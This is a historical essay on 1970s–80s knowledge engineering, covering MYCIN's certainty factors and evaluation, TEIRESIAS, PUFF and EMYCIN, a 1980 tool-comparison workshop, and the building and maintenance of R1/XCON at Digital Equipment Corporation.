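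Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming Yu's system. She also doubted that specialists elsewhere would agree with Stanford's numbers, and thought that defining the numbers more strictly would invite disagreement. Yu replied that it was easy to add a rule to MYCIN, but hard to justify it or to work out what had gone wrong when the program then recommended the wrong treatment. He thought his scale would help the Boston doctor by providing some reference points. The older bacteremia rules had none, and he expected that an outsider's new rule would probably make them malfunction. He welcomed disagreement, because lives depended on the advice and a doctor with contrary evidence ought to be heard.

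William Clancey, then a student on the project, explained the deeper problem with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

Clancey thought each of the three rules was reasonable alone. When all three apply, the original formula gives −0.71, a strong prediction of a dry day, but his own estimate for a cloudy summer day with some rain in the forecast was 0.5. Clouds and a forecast of rain are common in winter and unusual in summer, so they are much stronger evidence of rain in summer, and no single number for clouds can be right in both seasons. Clancey wrote that he had assumed for too long that a rule is necessarily modular because it looks like a discrete object.

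His remedy was to write separate rules for combinations of evidence that mean something together. This can take a lot of rules, since ten clues have 1,023 possible combinations. Yu thought these combined rules were unnecessary for meningitis because his clues were independent, and that keeping the clues separate let MYCIN handle subtle cases nobody had foreseen. Neither of them could settle the matter by inspecting the rules, because whether two clues are independent is a medical question. An editing program can detect that two rules mention the same attribute, but it takes a doctor to recognize that different attributes have a common cause.

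The exact certainty factors mattered less than had been argued. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, too coarse to represent all of Yu's distinctions, the list of organisms changed in three cases but the treatment changed in none. Even when the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, the treatment stayed the same in seven of the ten cases. One reason is that a single drug often covers many organisms, so the result may not apply to fields that need an exact diagnosis. For MYCIN, it suggests that choosing numbers was a smaller obstacle for the doctors than deciding which conditions belonged together in a rule.

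MYCIN's builders never found a tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts. Their best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this person a "czar".

### TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis, a graduate student in the group, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to take over some of the knowledge engineer's work. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), Davis argues that experts find it easier to explain a particular mistake than to say in general what a program should know. The DENDRAL group had found the same in its sessions on ketones.

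Davis demonstrates the program on a case from December 1975. MYCIN has concluded that a patient's infection may be due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and a species of *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong answer and works backwards through its record of the consultation:

1. It displays RULE184, which led to *Pseudomonas*. One of the rule's conditions is that nobody knows which category of bacteria the organism belongs to. The expert says that the rule is correct but that this condition should have been false, because the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*.
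2. It displays the two rules that could have identified this family and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert says that both rules are correct and that both were right to fail.
3. The remaining explanation is a missing rule, so TEIRESIAS asks for one that would identify the family in this patient.

The expert types a rule with two conditions, that the infection is primary bacteremia and that the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS misreads these as four conditions, and the expert corrects it.

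It then compares the new rule with a rule model, a statistical summary of the existing rules on the same topic. The model, built here from six rules, records which attributes such rules usually mention and which tend to appear together. In this model, rules that mention the infection and the site of the sample usually mention the portal of entry too, so TEIRESIAS offers to add a condition about it. It proposes the GI tract because that was the answer for this patient. The expert accepts. TEIRESIAS runs the case again, and MYCIN now lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The one new rule corrects all three errors because identifying the family blocks RULE184 and allows another rule to suggest the two missing bacteria.

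TEIRESIAS also used rule models to interpret what experts typed. It gave more weight to how well a reading fitted the model than to the words, so in Davis's phrase it tended to "hear what it expects to hear". This helped with ambiguous English but could repeat old mistakes, because it relied on the assumption that the existing rules were correct and that future rules would resemble them. In the demonstration, the extra condition made the new rule resemble similar rules and was true of one patient, which is weak evidence that the condition belonged in the rule.

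The demonstration is favourable in other ways too. Davis created the error by deleting a rule MYCIN already had, so he could be sure a single rule would repair it. The expert in the transcript is "Dr. Davis", who had written the program and knew how to phrase his answers. Davis presents the case as an illustration of what TEIRESIAS could do, and it does not show how a doctor would have managed using it.

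He also accepts that the method suits the later stages of building a knowledge base, when only a few rules are missing. Early on, whole areas of the subject are missing and there are too few rules to build useful models from. TEIRESIAS could list the topics on which MYCIN had the fewest rules and prompt the expert to add more, but it could not determine how many rules a topic needed, which might be two for one topic and more than a hundred for another.

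The infectious disease specialists who worked with the group never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. *Knowledge Engineering* still judges the experiment highly successful because it showed that working through a specific case helps an expert concentrate and that a program can use a model of its own rules. The group later put much of the code into EMYCIN, the shell it made from MYCIN. TEIRESIAS did not succeed as a way for doctors to teach MYCIN directly, which was the aim in 1973. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers as largely unsuccessful and notes that experts seem to have less time to spare as the subject gets more complex. The group also considered having a program read simplified versions of journal articles, but preparing the articles seemed to require as much intellectual work as writing the rules.

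### How MYCIN compared with doctors

In each of the group's first two evaluations, both on bacteremia, specialists approved about 75 per cent of MYCIN's advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why these results were hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments reflected views about what computers should do in medicine. Nobody could tell whether 75 per cent was a poor score, because the specialists had not been asked to rate human doctors in the same way.

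Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford who did not work on it each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received as a tenth set of recommendations.

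Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every recommendation without knowing who had made it or that one source was a computer. A treatment counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Source of treatment | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
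|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. It also covered the actual cause as well as the hospital's doctors did, with fewer drugs. The doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

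The study had only ten cases, and its lead author, Yu, had written many of the meningitis rules, though blinding kept his dual role from influencing the judges. The written summaries may have favoured MYCIN, since a doctor at the bedside can examine the patient. The results are good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists working from the same notes, but they do not show that it would have improved anyone's treatment.

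A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that any two judges agreed about a treatment only 59 per cent of the time. Where colleagues could score the judges' own choices, half of the judges did better than MYCIN. The low agreement makes MYCIN's 65 per cent more impressive than it looks. It also means there was no single body of expert opinion for a knowledge engineer to transfer. MYCIN's rules held the views of particular doctors, and equally qualified doctors would have written some of the rules differently.

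### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The group retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978, the year before Yu and colleagues published their results. The group had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons, most of which have little to do with acquiring knowledge.

The National Institutes of Health supported MYCIN for its first three years, but after that the group could get money only for its work on artificial intelligence. By 1977 the group's medical collaborators were moving on to other things. MYCIN ran only on the kind of computer found in research laboratories, and moving it to smaller machines would have meant rewriting it in another programming language.

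MYCIN was also tiresome to use. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and doctors had to type the answers, including laboratory results that were already on other computers in the same building. They could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. Most would rather have telephoned a specialist. The nearest potential users, physicians at a teaching hospital, may have needed the help less than other doctors, or at least did not want it. MYCIN's builders had expected a program that performed well on a real problem to find users, and later called this view naive.

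Slow knowledge acquisition did discourage use of MYCIN, mainly by keeping the program narrow. After about six years it covered only bacteremia and meningitis, which was too little to justify the cost and effort of using it. Some funding agencies had expected the group to extend MYCIN to other infections quickly, apparently by turning sentences from textbooks into rules. But more rules would also have meant more questions for users to answer. Covering more diseases would have made MYCIN even slower to use unless it could get data from the hospital's other computers, as the later program PUFF did from medical instruments.

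Maintenance also stopped when MYCIN was retired. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance partly to frequent updates. In one of the ten cases, the recommended treatment was a combination of antifungal drugs that had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Without such updates, MYCIN's advice would gradually have gone out of date.

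## How knowledge engineering became a field, 1977–1983

In 1977, Feigenbaum presented *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He described programs from his group at Stanford, including DENDRAL and MYCIN, and argued that building such programs is a craft with its own principles and tools, which he called knowledge engineering. In 1978, he published a paper with the same title in the proceedings of the National Computer Conference, whose audience extended well beyond artificial intelligence.

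### Knowledge before methods

In his 1977 paper, Feigenbaum proposed the knowledge principle, a hypothesis based on experience, which held that programs had to be rich in knowledge even if they were poor in methods. He supported it with a comparison to people from his group's 1971 paper on DENDRAL. People are the best general problem solvers we know of, but they are weak and shallow outside their own specialities, so a chess master is unlikely to also be an expert algebraist.

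He also thought that other researchers had come to share this view. He recalled that in 1967 people usually responded to DENDRAL by saying that it sounded like good chemistry but had no obvious connection with artificial intelligence. By 1977, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert were writing of a change of paradigm. They thought the fundamental problem had shifted from finding a few powerful techniques to representing large amounts of knowledge in a form that programs could use.

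Feigenbaum's case studies support only part of the principle. All the programs generated possible answers and tested them, and all stored expert knowledge as if-then rules. Some performed as well as experts, so these familiar methods were sufficient for some narrow tasks. But the programs' methods were too similar to show how much a better method would have added. The 1971 comparison of DENDRAL's specialised and general methods was more direct evidence, though it covered only one family of compounds.

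Feigenbaum saw the PhD and the medical internship as signs that much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, because beginners would not need to spend years working under a master if textbooks contained what the master knew. He still thought a knowledge engineer could uncover this knowledge by patient work, and that experts could sometimes uncover their own. Douglas Lenat, for example, though not a professional mathematician, had served as his own expert when he wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics.

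Apprenticeship is weak evidence for this view, however. Apprentices can learn a skill through practice and correction without anyone putting it into words, so their learning does not show that the skill could be written down as rules. The working programs are better evidence, because their rules came from experts and gave good results. Patient work could evidently recover enough knowledge for a narrow task, but a program's success does not show how much the expert left out.

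### The name and the job

Feigenbaum traces the name "knowledge engineering" to a 1968 conversation with Donald Michie. In the mid-1960s John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, described the subject as "applied epistemology", after the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. When Feigenbaum told Michie about DENDRAL, Michie called it "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum thought this clever but ponderous and unpronounceable, so he simplified it to "knowledge engineering".

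Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN instead cites a 1973 publication by Michie for the term. The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns a conversation and the other a publication. Both give Michie a part in the term's history, but they leave unclear which man used the shorter form first.

In Feigenbaum's description, the knowledge engineer has to choose tools as well as question the expert. She uses an existing tool if one fits the task or nearly fits it, and otherwise has to invent one. She builds an early version of the program and redesigns it when the growing body of knowledge makes the tool fail or run intolerably slowly. She also works on how the program communicates, so that users can follow its reasoning and step in when they have an insight that nobody had elicited.

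Much of this depended on handling people well. Feigenbaum ends with a list of practical concerns, including how to "find and fascinate" an expert, how much commitment to expect, and how to hold the expert's attention with quick feedback and steady progress. He adds that building a program could lead experts to agree about what their field knew, and that this agreement might be worth more than the program. The disagreements among MYCIN's judges suggest that experts still had much to settle.

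### EMYCIN and PUFF

Feigenbaum opened the 1977 paper with PUFF, a new program his group had built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco to diagnose lung disease. The patient breathes in and out through a tube, and an instrument records the volume and flow of air. PUFF combines these measurements with facts such as the patient's age and smoking history, and prints a report in the form the patient's doctor normally receives.

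The engineers built PUFF by putting rules about lungs into a version of MYCIN with its own rules removed, instead of writing a new inference engine. The MYCIN group developed this version into the shell EMYCIN.

One of the new rules, RULE 31, concludes that a patient's obstructive airways disease is emphysema, with a certainty of 0.9, if four conditions hold:

- The obstruction is at least mild.
- The patient has at least a mild diffusion defect, which means that gas passes poorly between the lungs and the blood.
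- The total capacity of the lungs is at least 110 per cent of the predicted figure.
- The air left in the lungs after breathing out, as a percentage of total capacity, is at least 10 points above the predicted figure.

Feigenbaum gives the results for a heavy smoker already diagnosed with bronchitis. The obstruction was moderately severe to severe, and gas transfer was only 48 per cent of the predicted figure. Total lung capacity was 127 per cent of the prediction, and the percentage of air left after breathing out was 21 points too high. These results met all four conditions, and PUFF reported obstructive disease of mixed types, with signs of both bronchitis and emphysema.

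PUFF had 55 rules, all from one specialist in lung physiology. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook contained them. The engineers and the specialist worked them out from 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases, and tried each version on further cases. The gaps and inconsistencies this exposed sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules.

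The group then tested PUFF on 150 cases that it had not used to develop the rules. PUFF's conclusions agreed with an expert's in about 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or only within one degree. The project took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than ten person-weeks of engineering.

This was very fast, at more than five rules for each week of one engineer's time. The MYCIN group as a whole had averaged two or three a week, but it also had to create the inference engine and work out how to represent its subject. PUFF's subject was also much easier. An instrument supplied most of the data as numbers, there were few possible diagnoses, and there was only one specialist to satisfy. It is unclear from these figures how much of the saving came from the shell.

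The test results measure agreement with an expert, not whether the diagnosis was correct, and Feigenbaum does not state whether this expert had also supplied the rules. If so, the results show that the engineers did their job of capturing one person's judgement well, but other specialists might have interpreted the same measurements differently.

A shell supplied the inference engine, the arithmetic for certainty factors and a way to conduct consultations. It could also supply explanations, although in 1977 PUFF still needed some work before it could give them. Feigenbaum thought explanations were the most powerful tool for finding errors in a knowledge base.

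EMYCIN removed much of the programming from each new project, but most of the elicitation and maintenance remained. The shell contained no knowledge about lungs, so somebody still had to decide which measurements mattered and where "mild" ended, get the rules from the specialist, choose the test cases, repair the mistakes, and update the rules if the instruments or the medicine changed.

A shell also suited only some kinds of task. The Stanford group adapted the inference engine of a program called SU/X for CRYSALIS, a program it was developing to infer the structure of proteins from X-ray data. SU/X identified and tracked objects from signals, in an application whose details were secret. Its engine built up a hypothesis in small steps as data arrived. This suited proteins, which were too complex for a program to list every possible structure and test each one. Choosing the right engine was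 therefore part of the engineer's skill, and a poor choice could make the expert's knowledge hard to express.

### Eight tools and one chemical spill

By 1980 several American laboratories had tools for building expert systems, and in late August of that year the tools' builders met at a workshop to try them on the same problem. The problem was how to handle oil and chemical spills at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where drains could carry them into White Oak Creek. A program had to help staff identify the material, trace its source, contain it and notify the authorities. Two specialists, Carroll Johnson and Sara Jordan, provided a detailed written description, and the teams could interview an expert.

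The teams used eight tools and had about three days. Five of them got this far:

| Tool | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EXPERT | Sholom Weiss and Peter Politakis | A working prototype covering the main stages of an emergency |
| OPS5 | Charles Forgy and John McDermott | 62 rules, of which they had debugged about 36 |
| AGE | Nelleke Aiello and Penny Nii | Eight sets of rules, some only in outline |
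| HEARSAY-III | Lee Erman and Philip London | A design for tracing the source, with part of the code |
| RLL | Douglas Lenat and Russell Greiner | A general framework and some incomplete demonstrations |

The OPS5 program could direct a worker to the source of a spill. In a sample run, the worker reports oil coming from one of the drains that empty into the creek, and the program sends him to the first manhole above it. He finds oil there and in the next manhole up, where the drain divides. The program sends him up one branch, where the manhole is clean, and then up the other, where he finds oil. It concludes that the oil may be coming from the building above that manhole and tells him to search the building for damaged containers holding more than 30 gallons.

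The results cannot be used to rank the tools, because the teams had in effect solved different problems. Weiss and Politakis designed their program to advise an intelligent non-expert. Lenat and Greiner wanted theirs to replace the expert, especially at night, when the staff on duty might not know how to deal with a spill. They also tried to describe everything generally enough to cover other problems, such as the search for an escaped convict. This took so long that they didn't start entering rules for the actual task until the fourth day. They accepted that a simpler tool such as EMYCIN would produce some results sooner when time was short.

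The workshop was mostly a test of encoding knowledge. Forgy and McDermott spent 24 person-hours writing and debugging their rules. They spent only a few of those hours adding expert knowledge and most of the rest on design. They would normally have spent several weeks getting to know the subject, and they acknowledged that the specialists had already done much of this work. Weiss and Politakis had so much good written material that they did not consider an interview essential. The teams' speed is therefore weak evidence of how long it would have taken to get the same knowledge from experts who had not prepared it.

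The teams also showed how they would express a set of facts in their own notations. One was that oil spilling into water causes a sheen:

- **AGE:** If an observer reports a sheen, the spilled material may be oil.
- **HEARSAY-III:** If a container holds both water and oil, there is a sheen on its contents.
- **RLL:** Oil spilling into water is one event, a sheen forming on the water is another, and the first causes the second.

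Each version is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but they have different uses. The AGE rule helps identify a spill from its appearance. The HEARSAY-III rule predicts the appearance of a known mixture, and the program would need further rules to infer oil from a sheen. RLL's version records the causal connection and relies on other parts of the program to use it. The expert's sentence does not determine which version to write, so an engineer has to know what the program will do with a fact before deciding how to encode it.

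Erman and London went further with another item on the list, which advised anyone tracing a spill in the creek to look first in the nearest manhole. They thought this was a poor rule, so they designed the program to weigh how much each check would reveal against the time and effort it would take. This might well have been an improvement, but the search method was the engineers' own, and the program would no longer have matched quite what they had been told. Knowledge engineering therefore involved more than transferring an expert's rules to a computer.

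Other groups at the workshop discussed what an expert system was and how to acquire knowledge, organise programs and measure their performance. They outlined the chapters of a book, which Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Lenat edited. *Building Expert Systems* appeared in 1983, and people who had not worked in one of the original laboratories could now learn the craft from a general account.

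### The critical bottleneck

In 1977 Feigenbaum had called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building practical programs, not in artificial intelligence as a whole. The closing list of problems facing knowledge engineers does not include knowledge acquisition by name. The problems listed are inadequate computers, difficulty delivering systems to users, a lack of reusable software, a shortage of trained knowledge engineers and difficulty getting money.

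Feigenbaum made a broader claim in a 1980 report on knowledge engineering as the applied side of artificial intelligence, calling knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" for the field. He compared the existing practice, in which individual computer scientists worked with individual experts, to a cottage industry, and he wanted more automatic methods to replace it. Knowledge acquisition, a difficulty that researchers had handled as best they could on each project, was now a research programme in its own right, with automation as its goal.

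The label "bottleneck" could describe a real obstacle and also justify a new occupation and its funding. There is good evidence that the obstacle was real. In 1969, Buchanan and colleagues used the word "bottlenecks" for their sessions with chemists, eight years before Feigenbaum's paper and long before companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems. The MYCIN group, working with different experts in a different subject, also found that its rules took a long time to write.

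But the researchers were also promoting their work. *AAAI Tutorial* (1980), a planning note for a course run by the new American Association for Artificial Intelligence, calls for "a stronger sales pitch" in the publicity. The proposed text describes expert systems as an important product of research and says that new tools have, in some cases, greatly reduced the time needed to build them. The intended audience includes managers who had to decide whether to adopt such methods. The plan uses PUFF as a story about building systems "in a hurry".

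The note includes a reminder to speakers to put PUFF in context, because building such a system is "usually hard". It also lists three bottlenecks in using large systems: acquisition, accommodation and evaluation. Accommodation includes keeping a knowledge base consistent and dealing with experts who disagree. Evaluation covers a program's ability to explain itself as well as tests of its performance. Much of accommodation is maintenance, so even promoters of the field described a wider problem than getting experts to talk.

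The sales pitch to customers was that tools had made knowledge engineering much faster, while the argument for more research depended on its still being slow. Both could be true, since a shell and a cooperative specialist were enough for a small, well-defined task like PUFF's, and larger subjects remained difficult. But the emphasis on acquisition was convenient for Feigenbaum's group, because it implied that users needed more knowledge engineers in the short term and that sponsors should pay for research into automating the engineers' work. His 1977 list of problems had included shortages of both people and money.

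Work on DENDRAL and MYCIN had shown that acquiring knowledge was slow and expensive, but not that it was the main obstacle to expert systems, since it was also hard to find users for both programs.

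## R1/XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation, 1978–1993

DENDRAL and MYCIN had trouble finding users, but R1 had a customer from the start. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, had tried several times and failed to write a program that would check customers' orders and work out how to assemble the machines. In December 1978, John McDermott and Mike Rychener of Carnegie Mellon University offered to develop one based on rules. Digital would not pay for it until it had seen a prototype, but its factories began using R1 regularly in January 1980, and the program, by then called XCON, was still growing in 1987. The name "R1" is a pun on "are one", the missing end of a footnote in McDermott's technical report *R1* (1980): "Four years ago I couldn't even say 'knowledge engineer', now I ..."

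### Turning an order into a computer

Digital gave its customers far more choice of parts than most manufacturers did, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Its catalogue for the VAX-11/780, the model R1 started with, had about 420 items. A typical system had about 90 components, including cabinets, circuit boards and cables. About one order in five lacked something the machine needed. Employees called technical editors looked for missing or incompatible parts and wrote instructions for assembling the system. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, Polit describes this step as a bottleneck in the company's business.

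R1 took over most of the editors' work. It read the order, added whatever was missing, and printed diagrams showing where each part went. It worked in six stages:

1. Check the order for serious problems, such as parts that need different voltages.
2. Fill the cabinets that hold the central processor.
3. Fill the expansion cabinets with boxes of circuit boards.
4. Assign the panels that connect some boards to outside devices.
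5. Lay out the cabinets and other equipment on the floor.
6. Choose the cables.

Each stage had its own constraints. For example, a master tape drive could control at most seven slave drives, so an order with one master and eight slaves needed an extra part to turn a slave into a master. Many of these constraints were not written down.

In *The Formative Years* (1981), his history of the project, McDermott attributes the failure of Digital's earlier programs to the amount of knowledge the task required. R1 took about a thousand steps for a typical order, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. The right choice depended on the parts in the order and where R1 had already put some of them.

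McDermott also thought Digital had been lucky in its choice of model. The company had almost started with the older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He doubted that R1 would have survived at Digital if it had begun with the PDP-11.

### One rule and its exceptions

McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, the predecessor of the OPS5 language he and Forgy used at the 1980 workshop. R1 is a forward-chaining production system, and its store of facts describes the parts on the order and how R1 has arranged them so far.

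One of R1's rules, ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-2, has five conditions:

- The current task is to assign a power supply.
- A module (a unit made up of one or more circuit boards) is in a cabinet.
- The module's position in the cabinet is known.
- The cabinet has a free space for the power supply that serves this position.
- An unused power supply is available.

When the rule applies, R1 puts the power supply in the free space. Suppose R1 has put the computer's memory in position 4 of the processor cabinet and the order includes a spare power supply. All five conditions hold, so R1 puts the supply in the space reserved for position 4. If another module still needs a supply, R1 can apply the rule again to different parts.

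If there is no unused power supply, another rule finds one with the right voltage and frequency and adds it to the order. A unibus adaptor, which connects the processor to a channel for peripheral devices, also needs a regulator called the H7101. ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-7 installs the supply and the regulator together, and a separate rule adds the regulator to the order if it is missing.

When the module is a unibus adaptor and both parts are available, the ordinary rule and the special rule both apply. OPS4 chooses the special rule because it matches everything the ordinary rule matches, plus the regulator. McDermott could therefore add an exception without editing the ordinary rule.

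### Why R1 needed almost no search

McDermott had expected R1 to work somewhat like DENDRAL, by proposing arrangements and testing them. He included rules to check whether each subtask had succeeded, but they proved unnecessary. R1 usually had enough information to choose an acceptable next step, so it could build a single arrangement without going back. McDermott called this method Match, a term he took from Allen Newell.

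According to McDermott, Match works only when a task meets two conditions. The program must be able to make each decision from the information available at that point, and the decisions must have an order in which each one affects only parts of the solution that are still open. For example, the unibus has a limited length, so R1 has to decide which cabinet each box goes in before it can determine whether a board will fit in that box. If it placed the boards first, it might have to move them later. People who did the job, especially those new to it, often made decisions in the wrong order and had to redo some of their work.

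R1 had to search when placing boards on the Unibus. The boards had a preferred sequence, based on their priority and speed, but they had to fit into a limited number of boxes without exceeding the power limits. R1 first tried the preferred sequence. If this failed, it tried less desirable sequences that saved space, and if those failed too, it added another box to the order. In a sample of 20 orders, R1 succeeded at the first attempt in 18 and needed three attempts in the other two. The average order took 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computer time.

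R1 is strong evidence that specific knowledge can replace search, as the knowledge principle would suggest. But the task was unusually suitable, because Digital's engineers had designed the parts to fit together, and they could be assembled in an order that rarely required undoing earlier steps. Chemists have no such advantage with an unknown molecule. Using Match also made R1 very dependent on having complete rules. Unlike DENDRAL, R1 had no independent measurement to check its answers against, so a person had to notice any mistake caused by a missing exception.

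### The exceptions experts left out

McDermott built the prototype after five or six days of instruction at Digital, repeated reading of two manuals, and some telephone calls. Dick Caruso, a Digital engineer, had already divided the task into subtasks for him. The prototype took about three person-months and had about 250 rules. By April 1979 it could handle simple orders correctly.

McDermott guessed from the R1 prototype's mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He suggested that four or five more months would be enough, and this became a commitment to deliver, by the end of September, a program that got at least 75 per cent of orders right. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then R1 had about 750 rules, three times as many as the prototype. He concluded that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

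The experts easily described the basic task in the form "when you are doing this, do that, unless something else is the case". When McDermott pressed them for the exceptions, they usually assured him that he had heard everything relevant. But when they saw R1's output, they would look at him strangely and ask how the program could have done that. The explanations they then gave seemed obvious to everyone. McDermott suspected that people who configure computers store their knowledge in a way that makes it hard to list the conditions for an action when given only the action.

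The experts, like DENDRAL's chemists, could easily state this knowledge once they had an error in front of them, so it was not strictly tacit. To correct R1, McDermott found the rule responsible, asked the expert what should have happened and how to recognise the situation, and usually added a more specific version of the rule. The later method of ripple-down rules made this kind of local correction its central principle. Discussing one error often reminded the expert of related cases, so a single conversation could produce several rules.

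McDermott's two-to-one ratio counts rules, which are an imperfect measure of knowledge. In the first half of 1980, he and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5. The rewrite took four person-months and reduced R1 to about 500 rules. They removed about 100 unnecessary tests and 50 rules for looking up information, and saved about 150 more by merging repetitive rules and simplifying R1's strategies. They also added about 50 rules, half of them for new functions. The other half replaced two pieces of ordinary program code, which McDermott had written because the experts had sworn, wrongly, that they had told him everything about those subtasks.

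The 20 sample orders are better evidence that exceptions dominated. About a third of R1's rules applied in every order, and another third applied in none. The remaining rules were spread fairly evenly between these extremes.

R1's growth over eight years was far from steady:

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Exceptions and more types of component added |
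| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | About 850 | New functions added and gaps filled |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

### Why the first test misled

In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's work on Digital's 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, of which ten concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. After each group of ten orders, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the errors and reran the faulty orders. The experts were very impressed and thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses.

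Digital then expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right before long. But between May and December 1980, employees filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders it processed. The reports had five causes, which were about equally common:

- Digital's database described a component incorrectly.
- One of R1's rules was wrong.
- R1 lacked a rule it needed.
- Somebody had entered the order incorrectly.
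- The person filing the report was mistaken, and there was no problem.

If each order had at most one problem, each cause affected about 8 per cent of orders, so wrong or missing rules affected about 16 per cent. The test had found 12 errors in 50 orders, or about one for every four, so by this measure R1's rules performed no worse in use than in the test. People had wrongly assumed that correcting those 12 errors would leave few others.

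McDermott later explained that R1 was still inexperienced because it had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. An invented example shows why 50 orders were not enough. Suppose R1 lacked 50 rules, each needed independently in one order out of 200. Any one of these gaps has a probability of 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, of not showing up in a test of 50 orders. On average the test would therefore reveal about 11 of the 50 gaps and miss 39. After the repairs, the proportion of new orders that still went wrong would be

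1 − 0.995³⁹ ≈ 18 per cent

Each remaining gap is rare, but there are enough of them to cause trouble regularly.

One result does not fit this explanation well. In April 1980 McDermott reported that R1 had processed more than 300 orders since the test and that experts had rejected only nine of its configurations. He does not discuss why the reports later that year were so much worse. In the meantime, orders had become more complex, R1 had spread to all of Digital's U.S. assembly plants, and the group had rewritten the program. The new forms also recorded mistaken complaints and data-entry errors along with R1's failures.

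### From finding rules to changing them

R1 gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 of them filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed, and the rest added functions that nobody had asked for when the project began.

One of these functions came from a complaint in July 1980. A manager at an assembly plant told McDermott that R1 was less useful than it might be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. But the plant did not add parts without asking the customer. It assembled what it could and asked whether to add the missing parts or ship the unconnected ones as spares. R1 therefore had to process such orders a second time, leaving out any component that needed a missing part, which took about 50 more rules. Better interviews with configuration experts might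 not have revealed this need, because it came from how the plant dealt with its customers.

Another 100 rules let R1 adapt its arrangements to customers with special requirements, and 100 more let it plan the layout of a particular room. These additions required almost no change to the existing rules.

R1 was also too slow for a while. After Digital moved it to a VAX computer in August 1980, an average order took about 15 minutes to process, and the company wanted less than two. Forgy was already rewriting the OPS5 software in a faster language, and tests suggested that this would cut the time to about a minute and a half. Unlike the work of supplying R1 with knowledge, this rewrite would not have to be repeated every year.

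Digital set up a group of 12 to look after R1: a manager, three people to collect data about components, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to fit the program into the company's work. Getting R1 ready for use had taken less than one person-year, so Digital was now committing more than 12 times that much labour every year. Some of this labour went into new functions and other computer models, but these also needed rules that somebody would have to maintain.

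The five people responsible for the rules each took about three months to become proficient in OPS5. Polit reports that the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over maintenance. When XSEL, a related program for sales staff, arrived from Carnegie Mellon, R1's maintainers had no time for it. Digital eventually started a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

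McDermott worried that R1's supporters had not accepted that it would always make mistakes. They thought of it as a program, which can be finished, but he wanted them to think of it as an expert, who keeps learning throughout life.

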